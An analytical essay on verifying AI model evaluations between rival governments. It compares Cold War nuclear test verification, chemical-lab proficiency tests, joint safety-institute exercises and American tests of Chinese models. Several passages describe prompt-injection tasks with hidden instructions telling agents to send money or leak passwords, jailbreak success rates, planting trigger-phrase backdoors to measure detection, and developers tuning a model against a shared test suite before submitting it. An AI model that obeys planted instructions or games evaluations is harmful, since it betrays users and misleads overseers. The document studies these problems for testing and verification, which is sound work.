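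Gregory van der Vink directed that study before writing his article with Christopher Paine, so the study and the article are not independent sources. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had reached the same conclusion in Senate testimony in 1987. The laboratory designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to excuse the Soviet Union.

Combining independent methods reduces random error. Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Combining methods does not reduce bias, because every reading is off in the same direction. To remove the bias, the Americans needed the true yields of some explosions at the Soviet site. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of this information, but only after ratification. The Senate was reluctant to ratify the treaty partly because it doubted the measurements. The data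 that would have improved them did not arrive until June 1988.

### Two explosions, measured by both sides

President Ronald Reagan wanted to replace distant seismic monitoring with an American on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable. The rate at which the cable shortens gives the shock wave's speed, which technicians use to estimate the yield. The Reagan administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for large tests. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could do about as well once someone had calibrated the Soviet site. Soviet officials preferred seismic monitoring, which didn't require foreigners at their test sites.

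American and Soviet experts began meeting in Geneva in 1986 but made no progress for more than a year. In December 1987 the governments agreed to test the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. The White House hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX, according to a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988).

Preparations took most of the following year. In January 1988 each side visited the other's test site for the first time. On 28 June each gave the other the yields, locations and geological data for five of its past tests. They also exchanged rock cores. Scientists from both countries measured how shock waves travelled through the rock, which affects the yield calculation, and compared their results in July. John Shaner, a Los Alamos physicist, recalled that the results matched so well that both sides were relieved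 (*Side-by-Side as Equals*, a round table of American participants, Los Alamos Science, 1996).

The first explosion, Kearsarge, was about 600 metres under the Nevada desert on 17 August, and the second, Shagan, was at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both teams put sensing cables near each bomb. The Soviet version used a row of switches that the shock wave destroyed one after another, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests*. Each side also planned to try the seismic method at both explosions.

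Both sides stayed careful about secrets. The rules ran to 105 pages, and signs by the Soviet cables in Nevada warned that guards could use deadly force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. In July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock from the Semipalatinsk site in crates that three Americans had packed. The Soviet team shipped two oscilloscopes to Nevada that were fast enough to record classified details of the American bomb, which the agreement forbade. Don Eilers, who had helped develop CORRTEX, thought the Soviet team's leader, Viktor Mikhailov, just wanted to show off good Soviet equipment.

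Eilers remembered good agreement between the two sides' measurements at both sites. But Van der Vink and Paine cite a *Washington Post* report that CORRTEX had measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported the Soviet seismic reading as 140 kilotons, the planned yield. If 140 kilotons was right, CORRTEX was at most 16% too high, well within its stated accuracy. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty. This was a reasonable way to treat a reading slightly over the limit, but the US government had been less reasonable about Soviet tests.

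### From the experiment to ratification

On the day of the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and did not intrude on secrets (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators did not finish the verification protocol until May 1990. They had to settle how much notice to give before a test and how many foreigners to let in, and engineers from both countries had to design devices that stopped the sensing cables from picking up classified signals.

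The protocol gave each side what it had wanted. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other country could use on-site shock measurement, seismic measurement or both. It could inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons, except that above 50 kilotons it could not both inspect the site and make shock measurements. Van der Vink and Paine note that putting the bomb at one end of its canister could distort the cable measurements, changing the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The protocol therefore defined standard arrangements, and if a large test departed from them, the other side could demand a comparison explosion that followed them. If a country carried out few large tests, the other could still measure some of its smaller ones, partly "for the purposes of building confidence".

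The Senate consented to the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990. President George H. W. Bush signed the ratification documents on 8 December, according to the Bush Library (1990), and the treaty entered into force three days later. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the protocol never applied to a Soviet explosion, although the two countries had spent years agreeing how to measure them. They used the protocol on three American tests.

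Van der Vink and Paine consider the verification debate "largely spurious". In their view, the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed a complete test ban and used doubts about measurement to delay it. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it works only when the other side announces a test in advance, so it could never help to police a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw these limitations as advantages. Paine worked for an environmental group that ran a seismic project with Soviet scientists, so he was not neutral, but the official's account supports him. Better measurement removed one objection to ratification, but it could not make a government want a stricter treaty.

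### Testing the chemical laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the international ban on chemical weapons. When its inspectors collect samples, for example after an alleged attack, the OPCW can send them to laboratories in member states for analysis. An accused government could easily dismiss the findings of a rival's laboratory, so the OPCW regularly tests whether the laboratories are competent.

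One laboratory prepares the test samples and another evaluates the results. Those taking the test must identify any relevant chemicals without knowing what the samples contain. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that scientists at Livermore get 15 days to analyze six samples. The tests also cover how a laboratory documents who has handled a sample and how it reports its findings, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

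A designated laboratory normally has to take a test at least once a year, and its latest three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. If it falls short, the OPCW may suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them suspended. The four appear to be those in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, the only ones with a C or worse in their last three tests. The two Chinese laboratories, the two Russian ones and the Iranian one had straight As from 2023 to 2025. Livermore, in the United States, had a B in 2023, followed by two As.

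Rivals can accept a common test, even when the results may embarrass them. But an A shows only that a laboratory can find a nerve agent in a sample, so Russia's straight As are no evidence of what it has in storage. Likewise, a good grade for an AI institute would be no evidence that its government was keeping a promise.

An AI version would be fairly easy to set up. A neutral laboratory could take several copies of an open-weight model and train some of them to misbehave harmlessly, for example by giving wrong answers about chess whenever a certain phrase appeared. American and Chinese institutes would each get the copies and report which ones had been altered and how. This would give both sides a measured detection rate, which the debate about AI tests badly lacks, though only for the kinds of flaw the laboratory had thought to plant.

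### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear limit applied to the explosion itself, so the yield could not change after scientists measured it, and the only remaining doubt was measurement error. An AI test, by contrast, evaluates a model that people will keep using. After the test, the developer can retrain the model, remove its safeguards, copy it or replace it, so someone would have to keep comparing hashes wherever the model ran.

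A country could not avoid the nuclear measurement by testing elsewhere, because seismic stations around the world detect any underground explosion of about 150 kilotons. An AI model in a secret data centre gives off no such signal, and this is probably the difference that most weakens the comparison between nuclear and AI testing.

Yield is also a physical quantity with a true value. If the cable and the seismometers disagree, at least one measurement is wrong, and an explosion of known size can help to find the error. An AI score has no unit and depends on which tasks the testers chose and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. If an American and a Chinese test of hacking ability rank two models differently, both may be sound tests of different skills. The Nevada formula is a warning, because competent scientists misjudged even a physical quantity when they applied it at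 another site.

Cheating on a shared AI test would also be easier to rehearse. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or below. A government that tried this would have learned the result only after the explosion, when its rival had the measurement too. A developer with a copy of a shared test suite could run it privately, adjust the model until it passed, and only then submit the model. Blind samples are the obvious remedy. New questions could serve the same purpose, but testers would have to keep writing them and keep them secret from the developer until the test.

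Secrets were also easier to protect in nuclear tests in Nevada than they would be in AI tests. A cable outside the canister could measure the yield without revealing the bomb's design, once engineers had blocked the other signals. An AI test would rely on secure chips to protect secrets, and a well-funded government might break into them.

### What the scientists gained from working together

Participants in the 1988 experiment tend to say that the measurements were not the main point. Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, said its main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, part of an online history of the two countries' scientific cooperation. He had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and he told Eilers that it made a difference to be able to "place faces at those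 targets".

The contacts led to work that nobody had planned in 1988. In October 1990 Mikhailov took an American delegation to Arzamas-16, the secret city where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb. Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart signed their first research contracts in 1992. In 1994 they began working together to secure Russian nuclear materials, and by 1996 the programme's budget had grown from $2 million to $45 million.

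The best argument for joint AI testing is that experts can learn how their counterparts think, even if the scores prove nothing about compliance. This holds despite most of the differences between bombs and AI models. The United States and the Soviet Union also used this approach before a treaty existed, concluding the *Agreement Regarding A Bilateral Verification Experiment and Data Exchange* (1989) on chemical weapons eight years before the global ban took effect.

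However, most of the people who praise the 1988 experiment are those who ran it. Relations had also begun to improve before it started, so the experiment may have been as much a result of trust as a cause. The goodwill did not bind later governments. Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* records that veterans on both sides exchanged warm letters on the 30th anniversary in 2018, while their governments stayed silent.

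MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, call Cold War work on verification technology "instructive" for the United States and China, though "not completely analogous". They propose that the two countries exchange testing methods, and the history of the 1974 treaty is a good reason to start before any agreement exists. The treaty's drafters made the exchange of calibration data depend on ratification, and the United States and the Soviet Union then spent 12 years arguing over readings that the data could have corrected. American and Chinese institutes could each test the same few older open-weight models now and compare results, before either government has made commitments it would have to defend.

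## Joint tests by allied governments and by rival companies

Three times in 2024 and 2025, the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union ran the same models through the same tests and compared their findings. They got different results from the same model, even though the institutes were on friendly terms, most of the models were open-weight, and nobody stood to gain from a particular score.

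### The Network and its members

The group first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) about the Network's meeting in Seoul that year, lists the same ten members.

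In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name without the word "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the mandate also changed, and the Network now concentrates on how to measure AI systems well. CAISI hosted the meeting. Two months later NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. So even a network of mostly allied countries is partly a place to promote national preferences about testing.

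China has never been a member of the Network, but the Network does test models in Chinese. Australia's institute has run tests in Mandarin, and Canada's has translated and graded questions in Cantonese. If China wanted to join, it would first have to decide who should represent it. The Network's narrower purpose might make cooperation easier, because a government can discuss how to score a test without accepting anyone else's view of which models are safe.

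### One model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, to find out whether three governments could run the same test and agree on the result. They used three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, so a model loses points if it makes one up. MMMLU covers general knowledge in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy to reveal much about a modern model.

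On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. But at first their results didn't match. The Americans reported 96.4% and the Singaporeans 89.9%, so the model seemed to make almost three times as many mistakes in Singapore. The American margin of error was half a percentage point, too small for chance to explain the gap.

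The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together and found two causes. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and a model that hits its limit too early stops before it reaches an answer. They had also written different programs to extract the final answer from the model's text, and a correct solution is marked wrong if the program picks the wrong number. When the teams aligned both settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

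| Team | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Set-up for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 was larger, and no bug was to blame. The Americans had spent extra time writing detailed instructions to get the best out of the model, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. The scoring rule makes such choices matter. An F1 score combines precision P (the share of the words in the model's answer that belong there) with recall R (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave):

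F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "10th century" and the model outputs "in 10th century", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so the extra word lowers the score from 1 to 0.8. Instructions about how to phrase an answer can therefore raise the score even when the substance of the answer stays the same.

If an agreement had set a ceiling of 80 on a test like this, the American team would have reported a violation and the British and Singaporean teams would have reported compliance, even though all three tested the same model and reported honestly. A government reporting on its own model would have a strong incentive to prefer the British set-up.

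The teams discussed two partial remedies. Testers could report a range of scores from several set-ups instead of a single number, and they could register their plans before testing. Registration would be especially useful between rivals, because it would stop a government from trying ten set-ups and publishing only the most convenient result. The Network also listed differences that are easy to overlook, including the hardware and the degree of quantization, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power to run. Two teams that both report testing Llama 3.1 405B can therefore have run slightly different models.

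Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team gave the worked examples in English even when the question was in another language, which may have widened the gap. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The second exercise did involve native speakers. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published a summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The full report came out that June and again in January 2026, as Vij, Chua and colleagues' *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The teams tested the safeguards of two open-weight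 models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

The English version had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Another 148 concerned privacy, and there were 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to test whether the models would still answer sensibly. The institutes translated the prompts into the other nine languages, although a few languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran all the tests, and an automated judge graded the answers as acceptable or not. People from the institutes checked the judge's grades and overruled it where they disagreed.

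On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score. They also give the size of both models as 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is right for Gemma 2 but far too small for Mistral Large. This is probably a slip, but a report meant to support an agreement would have to make clear which models the testers used.

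Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, with every language averaging within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Individual results varied more. Jailbreaks succeeded most often overall, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

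The automated judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. It disagreed on 5% or less in each of the remaining four languages, including English. The Mandarin figure matters most for a comparison between the United States and China. If all the judge's errors in Mandarin had gone in the same direction, they would have moved the score by more than 10 points, about as much as the largest gaps the exercise found between languages.

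The judge's most common mistake was accepting an unsafe answer because it included a warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a named address and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model answered that the hair would need its root and proper storage, and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader rejected it because the details would help someone go ahead with the test. Human graders were not fully reliable either. Some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had few graders to check one another's work.

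The Canadian team ran into a problem that better grading would not solve. It translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so copying the poem there was legal. An American and a Chinese institute could agree on the wording of a question and still disagree about the right answer because their laws differ. This would matter a great deal for questions about privacy or political speech, and much less for questions about pathogens, which neither government wants amateurs to make.

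The exercise also had a smaller cybersecurity part. The British team ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a benchmark from France, with Japanese and Korean translations to see whether language affected the model's hacking ability. This time the members agreed on the instructions beforehand and used the same software to read the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes found that members therefore spent less time reconciling their findings than they had in November.

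When participants in a joint test share a set-up, one of them has usually chosen it for the rest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines testing projects that involve African countries, classes the second exercise as "extractive collaboration". Singapore built the tools, ran the tests and led the analysis. Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili section, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Central control keeps the scores comparable, and Singapore had discussed the categories of harm with the other participants. But Cai Cuihong's call for reciprocity suggests that China would be unlikely to accept Kenya's role.

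### Testing agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools, such as an email account or a computer's command line, to carry out a task in several steps. The Network published the results for its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report is *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). All the members except the United States took part, although the teams used CAISI's version of Cybench.

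Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included. Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as a request to post some tweets when one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

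The teams tested a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one. Averaged across languages, the closed model passed about 46% of the tasks and the open-weight model about 23%. The closed model passed 57% in its best language. These pass rates are much lower than those from the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different, so the drop only suggests that agents are harder to keep safe than chatbots.

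The 46% score mixes safety with competence, so an agent that used the tools poorly could score badly without endangering anyone. To pass an innocent task with a hidden instruction, an agent had to avoid following the instruction without refusing the task. On the third group of tasks, an agent failed if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks for technical reasons. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each type of task, which an agreement about safeguards would need.

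With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 156), or about 4 percentage points. A model whose true rate was 40% could score from 32% to 48%, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance. Translation also added noise. For instance, if a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent would fail to find the contact.

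The teams used two automated judges and kept their verdicts off the human graders' sheets to avoid influencing the graders. Both judges did worse than the single judge in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to the shorter official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judges and graders often disagreed about agents that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders counted this as a failure, while some automated judges passed it because the agent had not finished the task.

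The two judges were more lenient than the human graders in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin. An American–Chinese comparison that relied on either judge might therefore have made the same behaviour look worse in Mandarin than in English. The Mandarin graders may instead have been unusually lenient, and the exercise could not rule this out. Chinese officials would have good grounds to reject such a comparison, as would American officials if the judges were biased in the opposite direction.

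The British institute led the cybersecurity part, in which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, anonymised as Model E and Model F. They used Cybench and Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They gave each model ten attempts at every task, then varied the settings one at a time. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, which is reassuring after the first exercise. The choice of benchmark affected the results most.

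For about half of the Intercode tasks, whether a model could do the task also depended on how many attempts the testers gave it. Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did so on 39. An agreement that limits hacking ability would have to specify whether one success in ten attempts counts.

Doubling Model E's allowance on Cybench from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) let it solve almost nothing more. The testers tried this because the model had used up its allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts, which suggested that they had stopped it too soon. In fact, it had been pursuing unproductive approaches. This was a good, inexpensive check on elicitation, but the result applies only to the models tested. Stronger models may make better use of extra tokens, so an allowance that was more than enough in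 2025 may now be too small.

The two models ran into testers' errors, such as files missing from the test computers, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks in other ways, and a more capable model probably would have. But such errors make a model look less capable than it is. This is dangerous when a test is meant to enforce a limit on capability, because a model over the limit could pass.

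Even a setting with the same name on both models could affect them differently. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. According to the full report, Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F did not, perhaps because Model F had two further settings that ruled out unlikely words. UK AISI's summary has the two models the other way round, so two official accounts of a friendly exercise contradict each other on one of its few clear findings. The full report is the better guide because it contains the detailed analysis.

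### Common guidance in 2026

The Network has since moved from running joint exercises to writing down what it learned from them. In San Diego, members and industry representatives discussed which principles they shared. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Testers should state a test's purpose before running it, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, report how uncertain the result is, and consider other languages and cultures. These practices are unsurprising, but the first exercise showed that even competent teams can have a lot of trouble without them, as three did.

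In Seoul, the Network completed its first guidance document on best practice. The document is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings and scoring rules make results comparable, how to improve elicitation, and common bugs. The members plan to agree on further practices, particularly for agents. Neither of the two posts announces a fourth joint exercise, but Singapore AISI reports testing agents for data leakage with the South Korean institute.

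The members have found it harder to agree on how much to disclose. This was still unresolved after San Diego, because the details that let others repeat a test can also help people misuse a model. For the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except for material such as chemical, biological and cyber test questions. These three fields are also the most likely subjects of a US–China agreement. Chinese institutes could still follow the public parts without joining the Network, which would make their results easier to compare with everyone else's.

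### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, the rival American companies OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, and published the results on 27 August. They went further than the Network in one respect, because each let a competitor look for faults in its models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they looked for made-up facts and for misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. Each hoped to find problems that the other's tests had missed.

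Both companies relaxed some filters around their models that would have interfered with the tests. But the public could already use these models, so neither company showed its rival anything still in development.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement, as The Information reported in September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had black-box access to the other's commercial models, testing them for flaws and possible dangers through an API, a connection that lets a program send requests and receive answers. The terms again excluded unreleased models, and each side promised to keep none of the other's data.

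*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cites second-hand reporting that the companies drafted contracts and then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan, a financial writer, suggests some obstacles. A tester would learn where a rival's model is weak, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. If a company released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger, there would also be written evidence for anyone who later sued. These are plausible guesses, but there is no evidence that any of these obstacles ended the deal.

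Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the two companies also sought significant control over what independent testers publish, because they feared that findings could expose trade secrets. A government would worry about military secrets as well, and would probably ask for at least as much control. But if the tested side can delete findings, a clean report is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

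The companies have continued to cooperate in other ways. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had also discussed setting up an industry standards body.

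If OpenAI had broken a signed contract by keeping Anthropic's data, Anthropic could have sued in an American court. The United States and China have no court that both would trust with such a dispute, so a promise not to keep data would protect them less.

### When one side prefers the wrong score

The institutes solved the GSM8K puzzle because they all wanted to. Singapore's first score was too low, and its team gained nothing by keeping it. Under an agreement that capped a dangerous ability, a government whose model scored too low because of a bug would have no reason to look for the bug, and might resist if its rival asked to see the code.

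Finding the bug also required the teams to show each other their code and the model's full answers. This was harmless with school maths, but in tests on pathogens or hacking, the code and answers would be as hard to share as the questions. American and Chinese officials could work through a dispute about a harmless benchmark this way, but for dangerous subjects they would need a method of checking that exposed less.

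Llama 3.1 405B is open-weight, so a team that doubted Singapore's score could run the test again. It could not do that with an unreleased model or one that an army uses in private. None of the developers was trying to cheat on the exercises, so the results don't show how often such tests would catch cheating.

Agreeing on method could still help a little with verification, by ruling out innocent explanations for differing scores. Before the teams aligned their settings, two honest scores could differ by 6.5 points, and a government caught reporting a false score could have blamed its software. Afterwards, the American and Singaporean scores were 0.2 points apart. If two governments had agreed that closely on a model they could both run, a later gap of 6 points on the same test and model would be hard to explain as an honest difference.

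## American and Chinese tests of each other's models

The United States and China already test each other's models without any agreement to do so. A laboratory in Shanghai published results for American models in July 2025, and the US government published results for Chinese models that September. American officials can download most Chinese models, and Chinese researchers can send questions to American models over the internet where the companies allow it. The two sets of results overlap in only a few places, but they give some idea of how well the two countries' scores would match.

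### CAISI and its first DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into a centre for standards and innovation (NIST, 2025). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include evaluating American and "adversary" systems, tracking international competition in AI, and looking for foreign influence and backdoors in adversaries' models. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets an outsider in, or makes a model misbehave on a secret signal. The centre is also supposed to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

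The centre has a new name because Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). It published its evaluations up to that summer under the name CAISI.

The first of them, on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives three results on security and political content:

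- When testers planted malicious instructions for an agent to find, agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords, all in a simulation.
- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.
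- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The first and third figures are ratios, which can make a small problem look large. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1%, or 84% against 7%. The 94% and 8% figures are much more informative because they give the actual rates.

Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That depends on which American models are compared. NIST's main capability claim compares V3.1 with whichever American model did best on each benchmark, and that model won almost every time. The fairest single opponent is probably gpt-oss, the only one of the four American models that people can download. In a table CAISI published in December 2025, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks with scores for both, covering software engineering,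 science, general knowledge and mathematics. The American lead was clear in hacking, where V3.1 lost to gpt-oss on both benchmarks and GPT-5 was far ahead of both models, scoring 73.5% on Cybench against 40% for V3.1.

The choice of reference models also matters when comparing safeguards, because a downloaded model comes without the developer's filters. NIST's summary does not name the reference models behind the 8% figure. The comparison is much stronger if they included gpt-oss than if they were all closed models with filters.

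In CAISI's cost comparison, GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar results (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025).

### The 2026 evaluations

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro. The model was about level with two-month-old American models according to DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

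The two sides mostly disagreed about which tests to count. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, to check that it was running the model properly. V4 Pro scored 90% on it, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But DeepSeek's report left out some tests on which the model did worse. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad. The questions in these two tests are also not public, so there was little risk of contamination, which happens when a model sees test questions or answers in training.

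To get from a set of scores to a lag in months, CAISI borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then fits the values that best explain all the results and rescales them so that a 400-point gap means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

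A single scale, though convenient, combines abilities that can differ widely. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind in hacking, where CAISI estimated its score at 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. An agreement about hacking would need the hacking score, and CAISI has since fitted a separate scale for hacking.

CAISI did a more detailed evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one from four months earlier.

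GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI set it to work as an agent building attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it refused none of the ten tasks. So GLM-5.2 could pass or fail a test of "cyber safeguards" depending on whether the testers asked for something that sounded malicious or just gave it the work. Two governments that each picked one of those tests in good faith would reach opposite conclusions.

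In July CAISI and the British institute jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published results a week after its release, before Moonshot had made the weights public. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting anything the testers asked.

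The Kimi K3 post gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of browser flaws. Two weeks earlier, CAISI, one of the two institutes that produced that figure, had reported 21.4% for the same model on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The gap is small, but it is nearly three times that standard error. It may come from a change in settings or scoring that neither publication explains.

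The larger finding has better support. In a study of open-weight models, the UK's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with separate sets of narrow hacking tasks and simulated networks. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that AISI found open-weight models to be four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. This fits CAISI's estimate of about four months for GLM-5.2. Because the UK is an American ally, its test is only a partial check on American bias, but AISI did use different tasks.

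### Which version of a model CAISI tested

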